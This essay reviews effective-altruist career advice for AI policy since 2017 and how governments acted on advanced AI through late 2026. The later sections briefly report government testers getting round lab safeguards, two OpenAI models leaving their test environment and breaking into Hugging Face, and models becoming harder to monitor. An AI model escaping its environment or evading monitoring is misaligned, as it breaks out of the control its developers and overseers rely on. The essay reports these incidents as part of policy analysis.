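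80,000 Hours gives five reasons for working at a leading AI lab rather than in government. Leading labs are likely to affect AI's development more than the government in the immediate future, and they have fewer senior staff, so each person probably has more influence. Someone at a lab also learns more about AI and is less likely to spend years on unimportant problems to earn promotion. Moving from a lab into government should also be fairly easy.

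OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that writes text, in February 2019, on the day Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell spoke to Wiblin. It withheld the full model because it feared misuse. Brundage, who had been testing the system for months, hoped the decision would set an example for other labs. OpenAI's small policy team had taken part in the decision before the public knew the system existed, which few officials in Washington could have done.

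These reasons weaken the case for starting in government more than the case for ever working there. 80,000 Hours also thought that policy work inside key governments was more neglected than work at top labs, and that people could move from labs into government if it took a more active role. Jade Leung later made that kind of move in Britain. But starting at a lab and moving later works only for people who can get one of the few lab jobs and who leave early enough to learn how a government works before it has to act.

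Clark gave the opposite advice. When Wiblin asked what he would say to someone choosing between OpenAI and the US government, Clark told 80,000 Hours that, "somewhat self-destructively", he would mostly encourage them to choose the government. He said that people at OpenAI already agreed on many big questions, while the government knew little about AI and had hardly any opinions on it. He thought that hundreds more informed people in government would make labs' policy teams much more effective. Brundage was more guarded. He agreed that a government career could have very high expected value but said that it could also be "a disaster and a huge waste of time".

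Clark's advice is more credible because he was recruiting for OpenAI at the time, so it went partly against his employer's interests. But a lab also benefits from having officials who understand its work and are easy to talk to.

### The conflict of interest

A lab's policy adviser is paid and promoted by a company that new laws might restrict. Officials who know little about AI may ask that adviser which rules are practical. Suppose a proposed safety test would delay a product by three months. The adviser may sincerely believe the test is badly designed, but has also spent years among colleagues who want to release the product, and supporting the test would mean criticising them. Officials cannot easily tell how much of the advice comes from expertise and how much from loyalty.

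The job can still be useful, because an adviser can win an argument inside the company that no outsider would hear about. Clark said that policy staff sometimes had to persuade the rest of the organisation to accept a position it had not considered, and that this often worked. But they can do this only while their colleagues trust them, so they have reason to choose their disagreements carefully. The problem can remain if they later move into government, because they may still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to return.

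The career advice had a milder version of the same problem. 80,000 Hours had taken advice from people at AI labs, who were as likely to favour their own choice of career as the officials it interviewed were to favour theirs. It did not mention conflicts of interest among its reasons for or against lab jobs.

People were still arguing about the choice years later. The career review *Should you work at a leading AI lab* called many of the considerations highly debated. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash preferred government for lab employees who were unsure they were making much difference, on the grounds that competitive pressure was prevailing inside the labs.

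### Starting the race by warning about it

Even people who thought policy was important worried that newcomers would make things worse. The contents list of 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, published in 2019, includes a section on avoiding harm. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* suggests that policy and strategy for transformative AI might be "the very riskiest" field the organisation recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work consists of getting rivals to cooperate. Failed advocacy can leave a new field worse off, as well as wasting the advocate's time. Parts of the second article were written after 2020, since it discusses the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but Brundage had given the main warnings in 2017.

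One objection was that talk of strategic advantage could encourage an arms race. An adviser who wants an American defence official to take AI seriously might say that the leading country will dominate the others. The official then asks for more money. Analysts in a rival country read the budget, conclude that the Americans are racing, and ask for more money too. Although nobody wanted a race, and the adviser wanted the opposite result, labs in both countries then have less time for safety tests.

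Brundage recommended talking about cooperation as well, but that helps only if the listener remembers both parts of the message. The press had mostly ignored what Putin said about sharing AI. Brundage also told people to discuss their plans in detail with experts.

Clark thought avoiding the subject was dangerous too. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he imagined the United States and China building swarms of autonomous drones in the South China Sea. If AI researchers had until then treated the military as an enemy, commanders might ignore their safety advice when it mattered most. He accepted that talking to the military could leak useful information. But defence ministries could read about AI without help from effective altruists, so silence would not have prevented a race. Brundage's warning is therefore more useful for deciding how advisers should talk to generals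 than whether they should.

### Being right and still losing the argument

Brundage also feared that poor analysis or sensational claims would discredit the field. An official who has heard one careless briefing about superintelligence may refuse to meet the next person who wants to discuss it, even if that person's work is good. The risk is larger for people from a small movement, because others may judge the whole movement by one member. 80,000 Hours therefore warned anyone associated with effective altruism that misconduct in government could harm others in the movement who wanted to work there.

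Ngo had listed being correct among the community's advantages and said it usually helps, but 80,000 Hours describes a case in which it wasn't enough. In 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that patients were much less likely to catch infections if doctors washed their hands. But he communicated badly and fell out with his colleagues, who came to see him as a crank. The hospital demoted him, doctors stopped washing their hands, and thousands of patients died over the following decades before other researchers proved him right.

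First impressions are also hard to correct. 80,000 Hours once promoted earning to give, partly because it brought easy publicity. It later said several times that most people should not do it, but many still think it is the organisation's top recommendation. A slogan about an AI race could last as long, and a government might act on it. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* lists such "sticky" ideas among the dangers, but adds that none of these dangers means people should avoid policy altogether.

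### One optimist in a group of ten

The unilateralist's curse is Nick Bostrom's name for what can go wrong when any member of a group can act alone. In his example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

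The scientist need not be reckless. Suppose ten people each consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If each person in a group can act alone and has an independent 10% chance of deciding to do so, the chance that at least one of them acts is 65% for ten people and 96% for 30. So a group of careful people can be very likely to do something that nearly all of them would reject, and recruiting more people raises that chance. If the group of ten acted only when at least six agreed, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

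80,000 Hours recommends finding out what the rest of the field thinks and holding back if most would disagree. This works best when people make different mistakes. The people in AI policy had read the same books and commented on one another's drafts, so most of them could easily make the same mistake. A majority can also block a good idea that only one person understands.

The unilateralist's curse applies less to many acts of government, because an official cannot pass a law or sign a treaty alone, and superiors, lawyers and other departments have chances to stop a bad proposal. But one person can publish a report, brief a senator or give an interview about the coming AI race, so the warning applies more to advocates and think tanks than to most junior officials.

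A commenter on Ngo's post raised a related objection to Pace's belief that most long-shot projects achieve nothing and a few do enormous good. The commenter wrote that small, passionate groups had often changed the world for the worse, and suggested that without the Black Hand, a Serbian secret society, the First World War might not have happened or might have taken a different form. Ngo agreed that extreme outcomes could be bad as well as good, and gave "perhaps also OpenAI" as an example. If so, taking bigger risks is not an advantage in itself, in policy or elsewhere.

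Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* had advised most people to hold back, and Open Philanthropy had been wary of early regulation when it funded CSET, but caution has drawbacks too. 80,000 Hours expected its warnings to affect cautious people most, who needed them least. If those people stay out of policy, the people who go in will be less careful on average.

### What about the people AI was already harming?

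To someone concerned mainly with the harm AI was already doing in 2017, the advice had its priorities backwards. Clark told Wiblin that AI was already worsening problems such as unfairness in criminal justice and discrimination in insurance. Brundage's guide also mentioned job losses. Employees had protested against Google's work on AI for drones and against facial recognition at Microsoft and Amazon. The victims of these systems could describe what had happened to them, whereas nobody could show that superintelligent AI would ever exist.

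People working on present harms can also find out whether they are succeeding. If a court stops using biased software, researchers can compare its decisions before and after. They can't run that test on a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe decades away. 80,000 Hours lists poor feedback among the conditions that make accidental harm more likely, so people who took its warnings seriously had another reason to work on existing problems.

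The advisers usually answered that long-term problems got far less attention. Brundage's estimate that they took up less than 10% of AI policy work supports this, but it does not show that present problems got enough. If 1,000 people worked on AI policy and 920 of them dealt with present problems, those 920 could still be far too few to check the software in every court, police force and insurance company.

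By 2019 Brundage had a better answer. He thought that both groups of problems involved the same companies and governments, and possibly the same policy steps, such as connecting labs or managing computing power. Both also raised the question of what labs should publish. GPT-2 is an example. OpenAI was worried about people misusing a system it had already built, but a habit of checking for misuse before release would matter even more for a stronger system. Brundage's 2017 guide had already suggested that people in short-term policy could build bridges between the two groups.

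The overlap has limits. A law requiring courts to publish the error rates of their sentencing software would help defendants but do very little about a dangerous system inside a lab. Officials with time for only one of these problems would still have to choose, based partly on how much they cared about people not yet born.

80,000 Hours told readers to choose an area of AI policy mainly by asking which was most likely to involve early decisions that would shape what happened with advanced AI. By that rule, an official would work on facial recognition if the laws governing it seemed likely to set a pattern for more powerful systems, and would otherwise leave it to others, however many people it was harming.

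## How many people moved, and did the advice move them?

The arguments for and against sending people into AI policy were based on the assumption that career advice would change what people did. Nobody seems to have counted everyone who moved between 2016 and 2020. 80,000 Hours has the best records, because it kept track of people who said its advice had changed their plans. Its reviews for 2017 and 2018 describe at most nine people whom it helped towards AI policy or strategy, none of whom had newly joined a government. It recorded more career changes than it described, so the total may be higher.

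### The size of the field

80,000 Hours once estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people researched technical AI safety full time, and that only "a handful" worked on strategy or on AI policy with a long-term perspective. The career review with these estimates was edited in December 2021 or later, since it mentions that GovAI was hiring that month, but the estimates are probably older. AI Impacts' figures for DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and MIRI add up to about a dozen safety researchers at the end of 2016, so a total of 20 to 50 would fit a year or two later.

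According to the same review, newcomers to policy research had until recently needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field fairly quickly. That requirement would exclude no one if only a handful of people worked in the field, so the two figures must come from different dates or cover different groups. 80,000 Hours did not explain how it arrived at either. The figures are good enough to show that the field was tiny, but not to measure how fast it grew.

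The review said policy jobs could absorb hundreds of people who could not get a research post. This figure and its estimate that about 200 entrants were needed were guesses about how many people would be useful, not counts of how many found jobs. CSET's staff of more than 50 in August 2021 is a firmer number, but it covers one employer and includes security experts who had never needed the advice.

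### What employers asked for

80,000 Hours also surveyed effective altruism organisations about the skills they lacked. The first survey, which 80,000 Hours described in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), covered 16 organisations in August 2016. Policy expertise was not among the skills listed as options, and only two organisations mentioned it in their written answers.

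About 30 leaders took part in the next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). Their views helped 80,000 Hours draw up its first explicit list of priority careers, which included AI policy and strategy.

The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), had 29 respondents. They put government and policy experts among the people the community would need most, but for their own organisations they mainly wanted generalist researchers and people with experience in operations or management. A law graduate who took the advice would therefore have heard that the movement badly needed policy experts, and then found that few of its organisations wanted to hire one. This fit the plan, which was for governments to do the hiring, but it meant that people had to find government jobs on their own.

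In 2018 Niel Bowerman surveyed 134 people in the community about what was stopping them from going into AI policy. 80,000 Hours (2019) reported that the main obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and money. Bowerman wrote his article on US policy careers partly in response. The survey suggests that practical advice could help people who were already interested, but it does not show how many of them later got policy jobs.

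### The people 80,000 Hours counted

80,000 Hours recorded 50 career changes in 2017 that it considered large. Five of the people it described were moving towards AI policy or strategy. Two already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety. The other three were at leading universities, where they had switched to AI policy or strategy and begun working with researchers such as Allan Dafoe. By then, more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming for technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours. In the year it published Brundage's guide, technical work still attracted about three times as many of its readers as policy did.

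In 2018, 80,000 Hours raised its standard for recommending technical safety research, and fewer people moved into that work. Some people it had advised in 2017 were therefore following a recommendation that might no longer suit them. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* notes that their graduate study in machine learning was also good preparation for AI policy. This is one of the few places where the records present policy as a direct alternative for people who had set out to do technical work.

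The 2018 review and its notes describe four more people. 80,000 Hours (2019) gave the first two as examples of its most valuable results:

- Cullen, a law student, had planned to earn money for charity in corporate law, or to work on environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy in 2017 and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job at GovAI. Cullen planned to join OpenAI after finishing at Harvard.
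- Michael Page gave up a legal career in which he was earning to give. He became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later joined CSET.
- Carina Prunkl had intended to become an academic philosopher of physics. She joined FHI and worked on the ethics and governance of AI.
- Caleb W had been a policy adviser in the New Zealand government. He began a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown and hoped to work with American policymakers afterwards.

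Caleb had left a government job to improve his chances of influencing a more powerful government. The other three had gone to universities, a lab and a think tank.

The points that 80,000 Hours gave to career changes also favoured those places. The totals below cover every field but leave out the single change worth 1,000 points and some later corrections.

| Points | Example | Changes recorded, 2013 to 2018 |
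|---|---|---|
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI | 20 |
| 10 | Taking an entry-level policy job aimed at a pressing problem | 133 |
| 1 | Gaining a 10% chance of making a 10-point change | 1,986 |

A beginner in government thus earned a tenth as many points as a new strategy researcher. That is reasonable if about one beginner in ten reaches an influential post, roughly the chance assumed in the article on US careers.

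Bowerman advised 46 people on AI policy in 2018, about a fifth of everyone 80,000 Hours advised that year. Under 80,000 Hours' original scoring, an hour of his advice produced 0.3 points, the same as an hour of general advice. Under its revised weights, an hour of his advice produced 0.7 points and an hour of general advice 0.4. His revised figure looks too high, because the new weights raised a 100-point change only to 150 points, which should have raised 0.3 to about 0.5 at most.

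There was no visible surge after the US article came out in January 2019. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported a net 11 new top changes for 2020 and 188 under a broader measure. He thought that 80,000 Hours had produced fewer changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. These figures combine all fields, so a fall elsewhere could hide a rise in AI policy. They also lag, because 80,000 Hours rated a change at 100 points, on average, more than a year after the person had received advice.

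### Who gets the credit?

When someone reported a change of plan, staff at 80,000 Hours judged how likely the person would have been to make it anyway. For the most valuable changes, they wrote case studies and usually asked donors or organisations in the field what each change was worth.

Of 39 people with 10-point changes who answered in 2018, 21 named 80,000 Hours' online research as the most important influence and 12 named its one-on-one advice. Of 13 people with 100-point changes in 2017 and 2018, five named the advice, four named a conversation with someone in the community, and two named the research. This suggests that the largest changes depended more on personal contact, but with only 13 answers, two or three different replies would reverse the order.

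Crediting a career change to one organisation is difficult even if everyone remembers correctly. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours imagined someone whose career change is worth 50 units of good. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both, each group can truthfully claim all 50 units, and together they claim 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any, because she would have changed careers without it.

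This kind of double counting could easily happen in AI policy. A student might discover the subject through an 80,000 Hours article, pay for a degree with a grant and then find a job at CSET. If the student needed all three, 80,000 Hours, the funder and CSET could each report the same career as their own achievement.

People also overstated how much 80,000 Hours had helped them. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review to explain in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some now said it had played a much smaller role. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' effect on these changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours rechecked its records, five changes it had scored at 100 points or more did not meet its new standard. It had recorded only 21 changes at that level by the end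 of 2018, so the correction removed about a quarter of them.

80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. It had been especially optimistic about its effect on people with existing ties to effective altruism, who might have changed careers anyway with help from others in the movement. Cullen was already interested in the movement, and Page later worked for one of its main organisations, so this problem probably affected AI policy as much as any other field.

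In many cases the advice may only have led people to move sooner. Page estimated that 80,000 Hours had got him into direct work two years earlier. If he is right, it deserves credit for two years of his work, which is much less than a whole career but could still be valuable in a field that was hiring its first staff.

In early 2020, an 80,000 Hours staff member asked several highly engaged effective altruists how the organization ranked AI careers. They thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. Some readers may therefore have chosen AI because of a stronger recommendation than 80,000 Hours meant to give.

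### What would separate the causes?

Someone who took an AI policy job in 2019 could have been responding to career advice, to hiring by CSET and other employers, or to governments' growing attention to AI. The effects of the advice and the hiring are even harder to separate because Open Philanthropy paid for some of both. It funded CSET and provided half of the money that 80,000 Hours raised in 2017.

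80,000 Hours could have used its waiting list for one-on-one advice to test whether the advice changed people's careers. About 3,800 people joined the list in 2018, and 80,000 Hours estimated that around 10% of them were strong candidates. It could have chosen at random whom to advise among equally strong candidates, then compared the careers of those it advised and those it didn't a few years later. Both groups would have faced the same job market and read the same news, so any large difference between them would probably have come from the advice.

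Such a test needs many people. In 2017, 80,000 Hours expected about 20% of those it advised to make a 10-point change within 18 months. If half of those who changed would have done so anyway, the test would compare 20% with 10% and need about 200 people in each group to be reliable. 80,000 Hours advised roughly 220 people in 2018, so the test was just about possible across all fields, but not for AI policy alone, which had 46 people.

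The waiting list could not measure the effect of the articles and podcasts, because people who were waiting could read and listen to them too. A researcher could estimate that effect by comparing readers with similar graduates who had never come across 80,000 Hours, before and after 2017. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share entering AI policy rose from 1% to 5% among readers and from 1% to 3% among the others. New jobs and public interest would explain two points of the readers' increase, and the advice would explain the other two. This could still overstate the effect of the advice, since people already drawn to AI policy are more likely to look for articles about it.

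Without either comparison, the most plausible view is that funding and government interest determined how many posts there were, while the advice affected who applied for them. CSET recruited many people from the security agencies, which suggests it would have filled its jobs without the advice. 80,000 Hours could make it more likely that some applicants were worried about advanced AI. If that was its main effect, the number of people in AI policy is a poor measure of it. A better measure is how many of them had that worry and would not have been there without the advice.

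### Where the advisers went

The advisers' own careers show how broad "policy" was. Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI's policy team by February 2019, and he left the company in 2024. His definition of AI policy was broad enough to include his work at both organizations.

Bowerman stayed in advising and, according to Todd, was in charge of all of 80,000 Hours' one-on-one work by late 2020. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum now lists him as the organisation's chief executive. 80,000 Hours has also moved further towards AI, announcing that it would focus on helping the development of artificial general intelligence go well because it thought companies might plausibly build it by 2030 (80,000 Hours, 2025).

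Carrick Flynn moved from FHI to CSET. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon but lost the Democratic primary. Of the three, he came closest to following his own advice to seek an influential federal post.

All three had worked at FHI, and none of these moves followed the civil service career path that Bowerman's article described. They had other options because few people knew the subject, and research groups, labs and advisers all wanted those who did. A reader without that background had fewer alternatives to an entry-level government job, and would have learned little about that job from the careers of the people recommending it.

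## How well did the expectations about government power hold up?

Governments acted on advanced AI sooner than most of the career advice assumed. In October 2022, less than four years after 80,000 Hours urged Americans to seek federal jobs, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. By late 2026, officials in Washington and Brussels were demanding internal records about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The advisers correctly predicted that governments would step in, but were less accurate about which tools governments would use, how long policies would last, and whether governments would push labs towards caution.

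### Controlling the chips

In its article on US policy careers, 80,000 Hours listed policy tools ranging from taxes to visa restrictions, but not export controls on chips, which became the main American tool against foreign labs. According to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, the first Trump administration mostly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. President Biden extended the restrictions to whole categories of advanced chips and AI hardware, and got allies to do the same. In 2025 Trump rolled back the broad controls.

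The controls affected what Chinese labs could build by making the best chips much harder to get. They did not require any lab, Chinese or American, to test a system or delay a release. Chip controls could help create the kind of lead that Allan Dafoe thought might allow more caution, but the company with the lead decides how to use the extra time.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, specifying which items they cover and where those items may go. Someone who understands AI could make a difference in such detailed work without being senior.

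### An order that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to report their largest training runs and share safety test results, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials were using computing power to decide whom to regulate, an idea the career guides had barely considered.

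Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required labs to tell the government more than before, but it did not require them to pass a test or stop a project that failed one. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so even officials who had drafted their parts well lost that work because of an election.

Some of the government's expertise survived. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still evaluates advanced models and, according to 80,000 Hours, is developing tests for dangers that include loss of control. The testing team was harder to abolish than a reporting rule, perhaps because officials who want to win a technological race also want to know what the technology can do.

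### Tests that labs can refuse

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It had no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depended on the companies' agreement. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had strengthened their safeguards after British and American government testers found ways around them.

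This is some of the best evidence that a government body changed something inside a lab. The testers needed technical skill and the companies' trust, but they did not need to settle Stefan Torges's question about Britain's legal power over DeepMind. However, a company that welcomes help with a faulty safeguard might cooperate less if the testers advised it to cancel a product.

The United States adopted a similar arrangement in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies run classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not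 authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The order almost failed. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #170* in May that the investor David Sacks and others had intervened to kill it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the rejected draft with the version Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days for testing, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version cut the testing time by up to two-thirds, but not to 14 days.

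It is hard to tell whether the order has made any lab more careful. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency director decides which models are covered and has authority over the standard, and that nobody outside checks the result. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Using them would take more time, but they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

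The secrecy strengthens one part of the original career advice. If outsiders cannot see the tests, anyone who wants to correct a bad one has to work inside the government or for an organisation it trusts.

### The army wanted fewer restrictions

80,000 Hours and Dafoe expected armed forces to want advanced AI and perhaps to try to control the companies building it. The strongest test of this expectation came in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

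American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

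At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the safety restrictions. The previous president, Joe Biden, had used that law a little over two years earlier to get safety information from labs.

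Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. A large lab could have withstood the loss of a $200 million agreement, but losing every customer that also sold to the Pentagon was a far bigger threat, and the court found that it could cripple the company.

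In August the court ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. It noted that it made little sense to call a company essential to national security one week and a threat to it the next. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). One judge dissented, and the company was considering its options, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In June, before either of these rulings, the Pentagon's technology chief said it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk.

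The advisers were right about the military's interest and that the state could hurt a lab badly. They had also worried that governments might make a race worse. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. A lab that keeps a restriction its rivals do not have loses the customer to them, which creates a race to the bottom.

The labs' expertise gave them some protection, as 80,000 Hours had expected. Officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, even while the case continued. But while the restrictions were in force, Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon followed them, because it could not directly see how the department used its AI. It also had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, which existed only in a contract.

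### Brussels gained powers that Washington lacks

In 2019, Torges thought the general case for working in Europe was fairly weak. By 2026, the EU had some of the strongest legal powers over advanced models, including American ones.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require companies to correct problems, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

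For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, 3% is the larger amount. A lab that takes in €10 billion a year could therefore be fined up to €300 million. If it had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €30 million, which could deter it from skipping €20 million of safety work but not €50 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Labs now had to prepare documents and explain their safety work to an authority that could punish them, even if they had not changed a model.

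The system had already faced a test in July, when two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed the incident, but Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. People who feared losing control of AI during development had reason to worry, since the authority with the strongest powers had depended on the lab to disclose the problem.

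*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several safety organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties relied on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

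The EU had also postponed some rules. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in certain sensitive decisions about people, will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact points would oversee the market, though the deadline was the previous August. The Commission could act against a model developer without these contact points, but the law also needs people to enforce it in each country.

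### Consumer protection and state law

American officials also used laws that predate advanced AI. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena is a legal demand, so the companies could not simply decline it as they could a voluntary test.

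Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would engage constructively. Axios reported later that month that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models. These effects were only possible, and so far the agency had mainly gained information. Under consumer protection law, the FTC can punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it would have a harder time stopping one that honestly described a dangerous project.

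Individual states moved faster than Congress. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and in May 2026 thezvi reported that Illinois was about to adopt a version that also required third-party audits. Miles Brundage was right to single out California in 2017, but New York and Illinois also mattered.

These laws may not last either. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* describes a December 2025 order aimed at overriding state AI laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some of them in return for a federal framework. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* cast doubt on a federal bill's prospects and reported that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in AI companies. A stake would give the government a vote in a lab's decisions,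 but also a financial interest in the lab's growth.

### No agreement between rivals

The expectation that governments might agree to restrain the AI race held up worst. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. The next summit in the series to be held in Paris, in early 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit", and the American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Dafoe had thought an international body that only set safety standards was almost certainly feasible, but neither summit created one with binding authority.

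In November 2026 the EU was trying again to get a global agreement. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and voter surveys suggested concern about AI and data centres had helped them. The EU hoped the election result would weaken Trump's resistance. Canada had proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Some demand for government action now came from inside the labs. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, described a statement in which about 1,337 employees, including senior people at the major Western labs, asked the US government to help pace AI progress. In June, Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development. These appeals fit the advisers' belief that even a cautious lab may need a government to slow its rivals too, though they do not make verification between countries easier.

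### Who took part?

Several people from this history held relevant posts when governments acted. Their titles are well documented, but how much they influenced particular decisions is much less certain.

| Government action | Documented role | What the role does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Ben Buchanan worked on technology at the National Security Council. Jason Matheny had held White House technology posts but was at RAND by July | How much either man shaped the rules |
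| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Buchanan was White House special adviser for AI | Which parts of the order he was responsible for |
| UK AI Security Institute | Jade Leung became chief technology officer | Whether labs would have made the same fixes without her |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel, Nicolas Moës is vice-chair and Charlotte Stix is a member. Friederike Grosse-Holz leads AI safety at the AI Office | Whether their advice changed an enforcement decision |
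| Trump's testing order, June 2026 | None known | |
| FTC subpoenas, October 2026 | None known | |

The EU panel has 60 independent experts, who serve for two years and advise the AI Office on the risks of AI models. According to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, they include two former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and three current ones, one of whom is Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel offers more influence than the earlier Cambridge submissions to Parliament did, because the AI Office can give orders to companies.

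Holding one of these posts is not evidence that someone followed the career advice. Matheny and Stix were already in government in 2017, and Buchanan and Leung had commented on the advice. All four were more like the advisers' colleagues than their readers. Nobody has shown how many ordinary readers had reached posts where they could affect these decisions.

### Was there time to climb?

The career plans assumed that people would have years or decades to reach senior posts. The table shows the time available from 31 January 2019, when 80,000 Hours published its US article.

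| Event | Time since the article |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | 3 years 8 months |
| Biden's order and the UK institute, autumn 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Trump's testing order, June 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| EU enforcement powers, August 2026 | 7 years 6 months |
| End of 2027 | 8 years 11 months |

By 80,000 Hours' estimates for the British civil service, someone who started when the US article came out could have had a middle-ranking job when Britain founded its institute, but would not become senior until about 2034. Reaching the top in the European Commission could take just as long. Readers could have helped to draft or carry out these policies, but very few could have risen quickly enough to decide on them.

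The next few years may matter more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. All the update's authors agreed, and they put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Before the update, even the author who expected the first milestone soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

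The forecast has changed a lot and could change back. The same figures also imply a 35 to 65% chance that AI will not beat experts at nearly everything before 2028, so slower careers could still be useful. But they give little support to a plan that works only if the main decisions come in the 2040s.

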